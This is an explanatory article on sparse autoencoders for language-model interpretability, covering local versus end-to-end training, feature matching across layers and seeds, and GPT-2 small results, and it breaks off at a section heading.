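# Feature-aligned and end-to-end sparse autoencoders: matching features across layers and training through the model

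## What sparse autoencoders are, and what it means to align them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can examine. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers ordinarily train each SAE on activity from one place in the model. Later methods link SAEs from different places or different training runs, or train an SAE against the model's final output. The word "alignment" has different meanings in different lines of this work.

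### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each token starts out as a vector, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector they received. Leaving out normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

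$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much SAE research, it has 768 entries. The numbers the model computes for a token at a given point are called its activations at that point. Each layer adds to the stream, so something layer 3 added may still be present at layer 8. This is the main reason to expect SAEs at different layers to find some of the same things.

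An individual entry in a model's activation vector, or an individual neuron in an MLP, usually doesn't stand for one recognisable property. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Superposition

A common explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than its vector has dimensions. A feature is a property of the model's own representation or computation, for instance "this passage is in French", and the theory gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. In the additive model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use, the activation vector is a weighted sum of $n$ such directions,

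$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. If the vector has $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be perpendicular to each other. With $n > d$ some must overlap, and a reading taken along one direction then picks up part of the others. This is interference, and it does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

The smallest case has two features in one dimension. The first has direction $+1$ and the second $-1$, so $h = f_1 - f_2$, where the strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$ are never negative. We can read the first feature as $\max(0, h)$ and the second as $\max(0, -h)$. If only the first is present, at strength 3, then $h = 3$ and the readings are 3 and 0, both correct. If both are present, at strengths 3 and 2, then $h = 1$ and both readings are wrong. This happens less often as the features become rarer. In the limit, as Shi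 and colleagues note, a thresholded decoder like this recovers nearly all the variance of both features, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks but said it was unclear how far the result would carry over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons, and SAE-family methods can return interpretable directions even without superposition. An interpretable dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model's features have the structure the theory assumes.

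### Encoding, decoding and the training loss

An SAE takes an activation vector $a$ with $d$ entries and rewrites it using $m$ latents, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds the latents' directions back together:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Latent $i$ consists of its activation $z_i$ and its decoder direction, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The columns together form the dictionary. Each latent is a guess at a feature, and the guess can be a poor one. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave their GPT-2 small SAEs 46,080 latents, 60 for each dimension of the residual stream. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues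 (2024) at OpenAI used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Training minimises, over a large sample of activations,

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The natural choice for $S$ is the number of nonzero latents, but a small change to a weight almost never changes that number, so it gives gradient descent no signal. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values. Halving every $z_i$ and doubling every decoder column would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers either hold the columns at length one or weight the penalty by column length. Local training means training on this loss alone, at one layer, without changing the language model.

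The function $\sigma$ decides which latents stay on. There are three common choices:

- ReLU: $\sigma(u) = \max(0, u)$.
- TopK: keep the $k$ largest entries of $u$ and set the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU: $\sigma(u) = u$ if $u > \theta$, and 0 otherwise, with a learned threshold $\theta$ for each latent.

An invented example with two dimensions and three latents shows the difference. The decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder uses the same directions as its rows, and both $b_{\text{dec}}$ and the encoder biases are zero. For the activation $a = (3, 4.5)$, the three latents have values 3, 4.5 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4.5 = 5.4$ before $\sigma$ is applied.

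| Activation function | Latents $z$ | Reconstruction $\hat a$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (3, 4.5, 5.4) | (6.24, 8.82) | 29.16 |
| ReLU, every bias −4.5 | (0, 0, 0.9) | (0.54, 0.72) | 20.34 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | (0, 0, 5.4) | (3.24, 4.32) | 0.09 |
| JumpReLU, every $\theta = 5$ | (0, 0, 5.4) | (3.24, 4.32) | 0.09 |

With ReLU, only a negative bias can set the first two latents in this example to zero, and that bias also reduces the remaining latent from 5.4 to 0.9. The example somewhat overstates the problem, since training would adjust the weights to restore part of the lost activation. But the problem is real, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses it to motivate JumpReLU. The L1 penalty adds to the problem because it pushes every active latent towards zero. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because $k$ fixes the number of active latents.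 Gao and colleagues train it on squared error, with an auxiliary term to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly and use an approximate gradient to train the thresholds.

### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The first row of the table has three active latents and the other rows have one each. Braun and colleagues examined a locally trained SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that had an L0 of 69.4, out of about 26,000 live latents. A latent counts as dead if it never activates over a long stretch of text (500,000 tokens in their case), and as live otherwise.

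An SAE with a low L0 can still lose information the model uses, so researchers also run the model with $\hat a$ in place of $a$ and measure the increase in cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the SAE lowers that probability from 0.50 to 0.40 on some token, the loss there rises from 0.693 to 0.916, an increase of 0.223. In the GPT-2 small case just mentioned, the model's own loss was 3.139 and the increase was 0.145, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens fell by between 13 and 14 per cent.

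Many papers instead report the share of loss "recovered", on a scale where 0 means setting the activations to zero and 1 means leaving them unchanged. This scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost anything scores well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2 per cent on this scale, yet with it in place GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

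Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and with the SAE inserted they become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token is the one that came next, the cross-entropy loss is unchanged, while the KL divergence is about 0.04. So KL divergence can reflect a change in what the model computes that does not affect the loss on the correct token.

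### Splitting and absorption

None of these scores shows whether a latent corresponds to one feature of the model. This correspondence can fail in two well-known ways, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies both.

Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones, such as replacing "math" with "algebra" and "geometry". In one of the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 model, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". Either level of detail may be the useful one, so splitting is not necessarily a fault. But it makes latents harder to pair across dictionaries. If one dictionary has a single "starts with L" latent and another has two, no one-to-one pairing is right.

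Absorption is harder to notice. In another of the Gemma SAEs, a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with "S" does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model was relying on that component. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but switching it off had no significant effect after they removed the "S" component from it.

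The sparsity term causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the token has both at strength 1. Two separate latents give an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent whose direction lies halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an L0 of 1 and a penalty of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. This lowers the loss, so training moves toward the single latent whenever one feature occurs only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues saw this in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one of them fired only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

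### What local training leaves open

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary. Swapping latents 5 and 900, along with their encoder rows, biases and decoder columns, changes neither the output nor the loss, so indices can't be used to match latents between SAEs. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) compared Gemma 2 SAEs at neighbouring layers by pairing latents with the same index, and found that their weights matched poorly.

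Reordering the latents is not enough to match the dictionaries of different layers. The loss at one layer contains no term for any other layer, so one dictionary may split, absorb or miss a feature that the next keeps whole. The same mismatches can occur between two runs at the same layer that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same across seeds. Several dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

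Local training also doesn't measure how much a latent affects the model's output, because reconstruction error depends only on the size of the errors in the activations. Suppose activations vary by 10 units along a direction that later layers ignore, and by 1 unit along a direction that decides between "he" and "she" as the next word. Missing the first adds 100 to the squared error and missing the second adds 1, so an SAE with room for only one of them will learn the one that later layers ignore. Braun and colleagues make this argument in general form, and add that an SAE with a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining anything.

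### Three meanings of alignment

These gaps correspond to three different goals, and "alignment" can refer to any of them. (None has to do with aligning an AI system with human intentions.)

The first is correspondence across layers, which means finding the latent at layer 20, if any, that captures the same feature as a given latent at layer 19. Balagansky and colleagues use "aligning" in this sense, and their method, SAE Match, pairs the latents of trained SAEs by comparing weights. Pairing latents after training is called matching, while joint training instead learns the latents of several layers with a single objective, so that the correspondence is built in.

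The second meaning of alignment is agreement across training runs. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train several SAEs in parallel on the same activations and add a penalty that makes their dictionaries more similar, as part of a method they call mutual feature regularization. Their GPT-2 small experiments use the MLP outputs of a single layer, so they do not align features across layers, as the name might suggest.

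The third is how closely the SAE preserves the model's output. Braun and colleagues optimize for this with end-to-end training, which replaces the reconstruction term with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. They do not call this alignment, and Shu and colleagues list feature-aligned and end-to-end SAEs as separate training strategies.

Meeting one of these goals does not guarantee the others. Two training runs can produce matching latents that do not affect the model's output, and an SAE at one layer can preserve the output using latents that have no counterpart at the next layer.

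*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) introduces a fourth, later meaning of "aligned": the encoder row and decoder column of the same latent are aligned by fixing their inner product at one. The paper reports that this improves agreement between seeds, so the method's effect, though not its name, fits the second meaning.

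## Training an autoencoder against the model's output

End-to-end training puts the SAE inside the model and measures how much the output changes. An early version also changed the model.

### Codebook features, a predecessor

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted a bottleneck at every layer of a transformer. Each bottleneck has a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. It compares the activation vector with every code by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), picks the $k$ most similar codes, and replaces the activation with their unweighted sum. Each code is therefore either on or off, unlike an SAE latent, which can vary in strength.

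Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned the codes and the model's own weights together on the ordinary next-token loss. They added the squared distance between the activation and the sum of codes, because without it the codes tended to grow and make training unstable. They used this term to update only the codes, because they found that its gradient could damage the model's abilities.

One of their tests was a toy task with 100 hidden states, which a small transformer had to track using MLP layers of only 128 neurons. Individual codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, against 70.5 per cent for the best single neuron at the same recall. Replacing the active MLP codes with those of another state shifted the predictions to what would follow that state. On Wikipedia text, a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 after ordinary fine-tuning,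 and 2.74 with codebooks on its attention heads and $k = 8$.

The drawback is that fine-tuning produces a new network, and the codes that describe it may not describe the original. Tamkin and colleagues also tried freezing the model's weights and training the codebooks on reconstruction alone, which worked significantly worse. But that trial also dropped the output loss, so it did not test whether an output loss could work with a frozen model.

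### Inserting the SAE into a frozen model

Braun and colleagues tested this combination, with an SAE at a single layer in place of codebooks at all of them. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on a passage of text. Record the activations $a^{(l)}$ at the chosen layer $l$ and the next-token probabilities $p$.
2. Pass $a^{(l)}$ through the SAE to get latents $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat a^{(l)}$.
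3. Put $\hat a^{(l)}$ in place of $a^{(l)}$ and run the remaining layers. This gives new activations $\hat a^{(k)}$ at each later layer $k$ and new next-token probabilities $\hat p$.
4. Compute the KL divergence between $\hat p$ and $p$, and add the sparsity penalty.
5. Propagate the gradient back through the later layers to the SAE, and update only the SAE's weights.

The paper compares three losses. All of them use a ReLU encoder, decoder columns of length one, and an L1 penalty on the latents. For local training the loss is the one from the previous section:

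$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

End-to-end training replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

A third loss adds the downstream reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the original activations at later layers and those computed from the SAE's output:

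$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\beta_l$ sets the weight of the downstream term, and $\phi$ is a sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the width of the residual stream. None of the three losses fixes the number of active latents, and their first terms are in different units, so equal values of $\lambda$ do not make two SAEs comparable. Braun and colleagues therefore trained each type over a range of $\lambda$ and compared SAEs that had similar L0 or similar cross-entropy loss increases.

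### Which errors raise the KL divergence

An approximation for small errors makes the difference between the first two losses explicit. Let $\delta = \hat a^{(l)} - a^{(l)}$ be the reconstruction error. The model computes its probabilities from logits, one unnormalised score per token, by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the activations at layer $l$. To first order the error changes the logits by $\varepsilon = J\delta$. Writing out the logarithms of the two distributions gives

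$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\varepsilon_i} - \sum_i p_i \varepsilon_i.$$

Expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order cancels the terms that are linear in $\varepsilon$ and leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \Big( \sum_i p_i \varepsilon_i^2 - \big(\textstyle\sum_i p_i \varepsilon_i\big)^2 \Big) = \tfrac12\, \delta^\top J^\top F J\, \delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top.$$

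The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Braun and colleagues put $\hat p$ first in the divergence, but the second-order term is the same in either order.

Local training minimizes the squared error $\delta^\top \delta$, which penalizes an error of a given size equally in every direction. End-to-end training in effect minimizes $\delta^\top J^\top F J \delta$ instead. If $J\delta = 0$, the later layers do not carry the error to the logits, so it adds nothing to the loss, however large it is. An error that raises every logit by the same amount also adds nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. An error that changes only the logits of tokens with almost no probability adds almost nothing. Because attention moves information between tokens, the end-to-end loss also includes an error's effect on the predictions at later positions.

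The formula holds only near the original activations, but some large changes are harmless too. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, before each block uses the residual stream and again before it computes the logits. Halving the whole vector just before the final normalisation would therefore leave the output essentially unchanged. Halving it at an earlier layer would make it smaller relative to what later blocks add, so the effect would depend on how much they add.

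### A worked example

In a made-up example, an activation has two coordinates. The first, $a_1$, is $+3$ or $-3$ and has no effect on the output. The second, $a_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and is the logit gap between the only two possible next tokens. All four combinations are equally common. When $a_2 = 1$, the first token has probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$ and the second 0.269. When $a_2 = -1$, the probabilities swap.

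The SAE has a single latent, which is enough to reproduce both values of one coordinate because the decoder bias can supply the negative value and the latent add the difference. For $a_1$, the bias would be $-3$ and the latent's activation would be 0 or 6. The other coordinate is then always zero in the reconstruction.

If the SAE keeps $a_1$ and drops $a_2$, the model gives each token probability 0.5, and

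$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.731} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.269} \approx 0.120 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The value is the same for both signs of $a_2$.

| Coordinate kept | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.120 |
| $a_2$ | 9 | 0 |

Minimising squared error favours keeping $a_1$, while minimising KL divergence favours keeping $a_2$. The second-order approximation to the KL divergence also favours $a_2$. Its matrix $J^\top F J$ has $0.731 \times 0.269 \approx 0.197$ in the entry for $a_2$ and zeros everywhere else, so it estimates a KL divergence of about 0.098 from dropping $a_2$ and zero from dropping $a_1$. These estimates are rough because an error of 1 in a logit gap is too large for the second-order formula to be accurate. *Features that Make a Difference*, by Olmo, Wilson and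 colleagues, describes the same bias in ordinary SAEs, which tend to neglect features that have small activations but strongly influence the output.

The downstream term brings back some of the squared error. The residual stream is a running sum, so an error at layer 6 is still there at layer 9 unless something in between cancels it. Suppose the next layer in the example passes both coordinates on unchanged, and the downstream term has weight $w$. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, the loss is now $9w$ if the SAE keeps $a_2$ and $0.120 + w$ if it keeps $a_1$. Keeping $a_2$ gives the lower loss only when $w$ is below 0.015. Above that, the SAE goes back to representing $a_1$, which has no effect on the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the downstream term may encourage less functionally important features, by which they mean ones that matter less for explaining the model's behaviour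 on the training distribution. They set $\beta_l$ to 2.5 for layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 for layer 10, halved the KL term, and say a different weighting would probably be better.

### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiment used the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before the attention block of layer 6 (counting its twelve layers from 0). Each SAE had 46,080 latents and trained on about 410 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and most training settings to suit the local SAE and reused them for the other two, which if anything favours the local baseline. They repeated the comparison at layers 2 and 10.

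This table compares SAEs with roughly similar loss increases:

| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end plus downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
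| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end plus downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE uses 27.5 active latents per token (L0), compared with 69.4 for the local SAE at a similar loss increase. The downstream variant uses 36.8, with a somewhat smaller loss increase. These figures are the same in Braun and colleagues' May 2024 preprint and the later NeurIPS version, though an appendix table in both gives layer 6 losses that differ by 0.001. The loss increases do not match exactly, and at layer 10 the downstream SAE has a larger one than the local SAE (0.144 against 0.122), so its lower L0 there comes partly from giving up accuracy.

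Comparing SAEs with similar L0 avoids that problem. Each cell gives the loss increase, followed by the L0 in brackets:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end plus downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

The gain is large at layers 2 and 6 and smaller at layer 10, where the loss increase falls by 35 per cent with end-to-end training and 29 per cent with the downstream variant. Both of those SAEs also use fewer active latents than the local one, so the gap would be slightly wider if all three used the same number. At layer 6, Braun and colleagues report that the loss increase of both new types is less than 45 per cent of the local SAE's across L0 values from 50 to 300. End-to-end training also outperformed local training in a few runs on TinyStories-1M,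 a one-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories.

An SAE trained on a quantity closely related to cross-entropy loss would be expected to improve that loss. The number of live latents is more informative, because none of the training losses includes it. For a similar loss increase, both new types have fewer live latents than the local SAE at all three layers. For a similar L0, the downstream variant still has fewer than the local SAE, but the purely end-to-end SAE has more at layer 2 (20,000 against 18,000) and layer 6 (25,000 against 21,000). Raising the learning rate above the value used in the main runs reduced the number of live latents for every type, with little effect on the trade-off between L0 and loss, but it could also make L0 climb during training.

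On one Nvidia A100 GPU, local training at layer 6 took 4 hours 45 minutes, and the two new methods took 11 hours 20 minutes and 11 hours 24 minutes. The paper reports that the new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training across the three layers. In a talk in October 2024, Braun and colleagues gave a single figure of 2.5 times. The ratio was highest at layer 2, where local training needs only the first few layers of the model, while end-to-end training needs all of them and sends the gradient back through most of them.

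More computation did not close the gap. Enlarging the local SAE's dictionary from 60 to 100 times the width of the stream, or doubling its training data, made no noticeable difference to its trade-off between L0 and loss. Braun and colleagues did not run significance tests on these gaps across seeds, because of the cost. A sample of repeated runs with a second seed gave similar L0 and loss for all three types, and the gaps at layers 2 and 6 are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. (Short fine-tuning can lower the cost considerably, as the next section explains.)

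### A direction the output hardly depends on

In layer 10, the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most, is a real counterpart to $a_1$. It has very large values at the first token of a passage and smaller ones elsewhere. The local SAE reproduced this component faithfully. The downstream SAE reproduced it well at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between the original and reconstructed values, but at other positions the correlation was only 0.262.

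To see whether the missing information mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component's values in the original model, at all positions after the first, with values from other passages. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than doing the same to any other of the first 30 principal components. The local SAE had 593 latents in a cluster of directions pointing partly away from this component, compared with two in the downstream SAE.

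This confirms that local training uses latents to represent variation that hardly affects the output. But the 593 latents are under 2 per cent of the local SAE's live latents at that layer, so this one direction accounts for only a small part of the difference in dictionary size.

Other differences at layer 6 suggest that the downstream SAE splits features less. The local SAE has separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "Directed by", while the downstream SAE's latents cover "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In one region of a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions, 67 local latents and 3 downstream ones promote words that open a new sentence, such as "However" or "Finally". Some of the local ones seem to differ only in the kind of text they respond to, such as technical writing or baking recipes. In another region, however, 48 downstream latents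 and 2 local ones respond mostly to the marker between documents and to line breaks.

As a rough measure of splitting, Braun and colleagues took the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The mean was 0.166 higher for the local SAE than for the purely end-to-end one and 0.04 higher than for the downstream variant, so the local SAE's directions are closer together. The measure is hard to interpret for the purely end-to-end SAE, because two of its latents could have nearly the same effect on the output while their decoder directions differ in components that do not affect it.

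### Different routes to the same output

An SAE can match the model's output while changing how the later layers compute it. The worked example shows this if we add a third coordinate, $a_3$, that is always zero on the training text. The later layers would add $10a_3$ to the logit gap if it were not zero. An end-to-end SAE can detect the sign of $a_2$, drop $a_2$ from its reconstruction, and set $a_3$ to $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ instead. The output is still exactly right, but the latent needs only a tenth of the activation it would need to reproduce $a_2$. Its L1 penalty is therefore a tenth as large and the total loss is lower, even though the original model never uses the latent's decoder direction on this text.

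Braun and colleagues raised this possibility in general terms and added the downstream term because of it. In the example, the wrong route leaves $a_2$ missing and $a_3$ slightly off at later layers, which adds $1.01w$ to the loss. The wrong route no longer lowers the total loss once $1.01w$ exceeds the L1 penalty it saves.

The measurements on GPT-2 small are consistent with the concern. The purely end-to-end SAE at layer 6 increased the loss by almost the same amount as the local SAE, but it moved the activations much further from the originals at layer 6 and at every later layer. The downstream variant's error was also larger than the local SAE's at layer 6, but became nearly identical to it in later layers. SAEs at layers 2 and 10 showed the same pattern.

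Part of this error is in scale. Excluding the first token, the purely end-to-end SAE's output averaged 31 per cent of the original vector's length at layer 6 and 15 per cent at layer 10, compared with 92 and 91 per cent for the local SAE. Layer normalisation can compensate for this shrinkage in the input to later blocks. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs did much better, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The downstream variant also shrank its outputs, to 56 per cent of the original length at layer 6 and 32 per cent at layer 10. Downstream training therefore repairs later activations but still leaves a poor reconstruction at the SAE's own layer.

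Downstream error can be high because the model computes its output differently, as with $a_3$, or because activations differ in ways that later layers do not use, which is harmless. The measure cannot distinguish between these cases.

Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds is a more informative check. Braun and colleagues trained two SAEs of each type and, for each decoder direction in one, found the most similar direction in the other. Most latents in the local SAEs and the downstream variant had a close counterpart. The purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different latents between seeds, although their L0 and loss were similar. Braun and colleagues conclude that many different sets of latents can produce the same output distribution.

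This could happen in the extended example if a fourth coordinate had the same effect on the logit gap as $a_3$. Using either one would then give exactly the same loss, and the random starting weights would determine which one the autoencoder used. A researcher who examined a single run could not tell that its latents were one choice among many. Adding the downstream term removes most of this freedom by constraining later activations.

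The comparison shows that purely end-to-end training is much less stable than the other two methods, but not that those two are stable. Nearest-neighbour similarity can overstate the agreement between two dictionaries because several latents in one can share the same nearest neighbour in the other. Later evidence on local SAEs is less reassuring ("Making separate training runs agree").

The downstream variant also learns latents closer to those of the local SAE, though they fall into two groups, those with a close local counterpart and those with none. Braun and colleagues suggest that the overlap makes a local SAE a good starting point for training the downstream variant.

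### Interpretability scores and a grammar test

Latents that preserve the output are of limited use if nobody can tell what they represent, so Braun and colleagues tested their interpretability with an automated procedure. For each latent, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation based on five passages where the latent was most active. GPT-3.5 Turbo then predicted the latent's activations from that explanation on a random sample of 20 strongly activating passages, and the latent's score was the accuracy of these predictions. They scored about 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE.

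The published comparison covers the local SAE and the downstream variant. A positive difference means that the downstream variant scored higher:

| Matched on | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar L0 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| Similar loss increase | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals. At similar loss increases, the downstream latents scored significantly higher at layers 2 and 6. At similar L0, there was no significant difference at any layer. The advantage may therefore come from the output loss allowing fewer active latents per token, rather than from clearer latents at a given sparsity. However, the intervals at similar L0 are wide enough that a difference of about 0.05 in either direction can't be ruled out.

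The procedure measures less than its name suggests. Both steps use passages on which the latent is strongly active, so the score provides little evidence about weak activations, which are usually far more numerous, or about text on which the explanation wrongly predicts activity. The procedure also tests only what activates a latent, not how the latent affects the output. A latent that responds to an obvious property of the text but affects the output by an unusual route, as in the $a_3$ example, could score very well. Braun and colleagues call the score imperfect and use it mainly to check that better training losses have not come with much less interpretable latents, which is a fair use.

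The NeurIPS version adds a test of subject-verb agreement, using 1,000 examples of each of four sentence types. The model had to prefer the correct verb form after a phrase such as "The secretary near the cars". The score, called faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains with the SAE inserted. Removing the residual stream scores 0 per cent, and the original model scores 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means the preference is stronger than in the original model.

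No method was clearly better. Among the layer 6 SAEs with similar loss increases, the local one scored 96.0 per cent and the downstream variant 79.2 per cent on sentences like the one above. With a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", the local SAE scored 79.0 per cent and the downstream variant 95.5. The lowest scores came from a local SAE at layer 10, but Braun and colleagues find no pattern across tasks and suggest that results on individual tasks may be too noisy to distinguish the methods.

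A second test at layer 6 replaced all but the most influential latents with their average activations. The purely end-to-end SAE preserved most of the verb preference with comparatively few latents, while the local and downstream SAEs needed more and gave similar results to each other. End-to-end training may isolate what the model uses for grammar, but the SAE could equally have found its own compact way to preserve the preference. The purely end-to-end SAE is also the one whose latents change with the random seed, so the test doesn't favour the first explanation.

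### The Goodhart objection

End-to-end training optimises almost the same quantity that researchers were already using to judge SAEs, the increase in cross-entropy loss. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a locally trained SAE preserves the output, that is some evidence that it has captured what the model uses. The evidence is weaker if the SAE was trained to preserve the output, because it may have found another way to do so.

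They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and should therefore optimise measures of this directly. This is persuasive as an argument about what an SAE should achieve. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately but ruins the network's predictions has missed something important, and there is no good reason to leave those predictions out of the loss.

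But an SAE can preserve the model's performance without explaining it. The SAE that uses $a_3$ preserves the output perfectly but misrepresents how the model produces it. In GPT-2 small, purely end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds scored about equally well with quite different latents, so a good score cannot show that the model uses a particular set of latents.

The downstream variant partly addresses this by also requiring similar activations at later layers. But this makes low downstream error a training target, so it is no longer independent evidence. Agreement across seeds still is, since no term in the loss rewards it. But local SAEs agree across seeds by the same measure, even though they use latents to represent variation that hardly affects the output. Agreement therefore shows that the training objective leads to a fairly definite set of features, which need not be the model's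 own.

The reply also doesn't cover text unlike the training data. Braun and colleagues define functional importance relative to the training distribution, so an SAE can drop a feature that determines the output only in rare situations and leave the average KL divergence almost unchanged. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect rare behaviour. Local training would only sometimes keep such a feature, depending on how large its activations are. Determining whether either kind of SAE describes the model's computation requires tests that neither loss optimises ("Tests of whether the resulting features are more faithful").

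## Cheaper ways to train against the output

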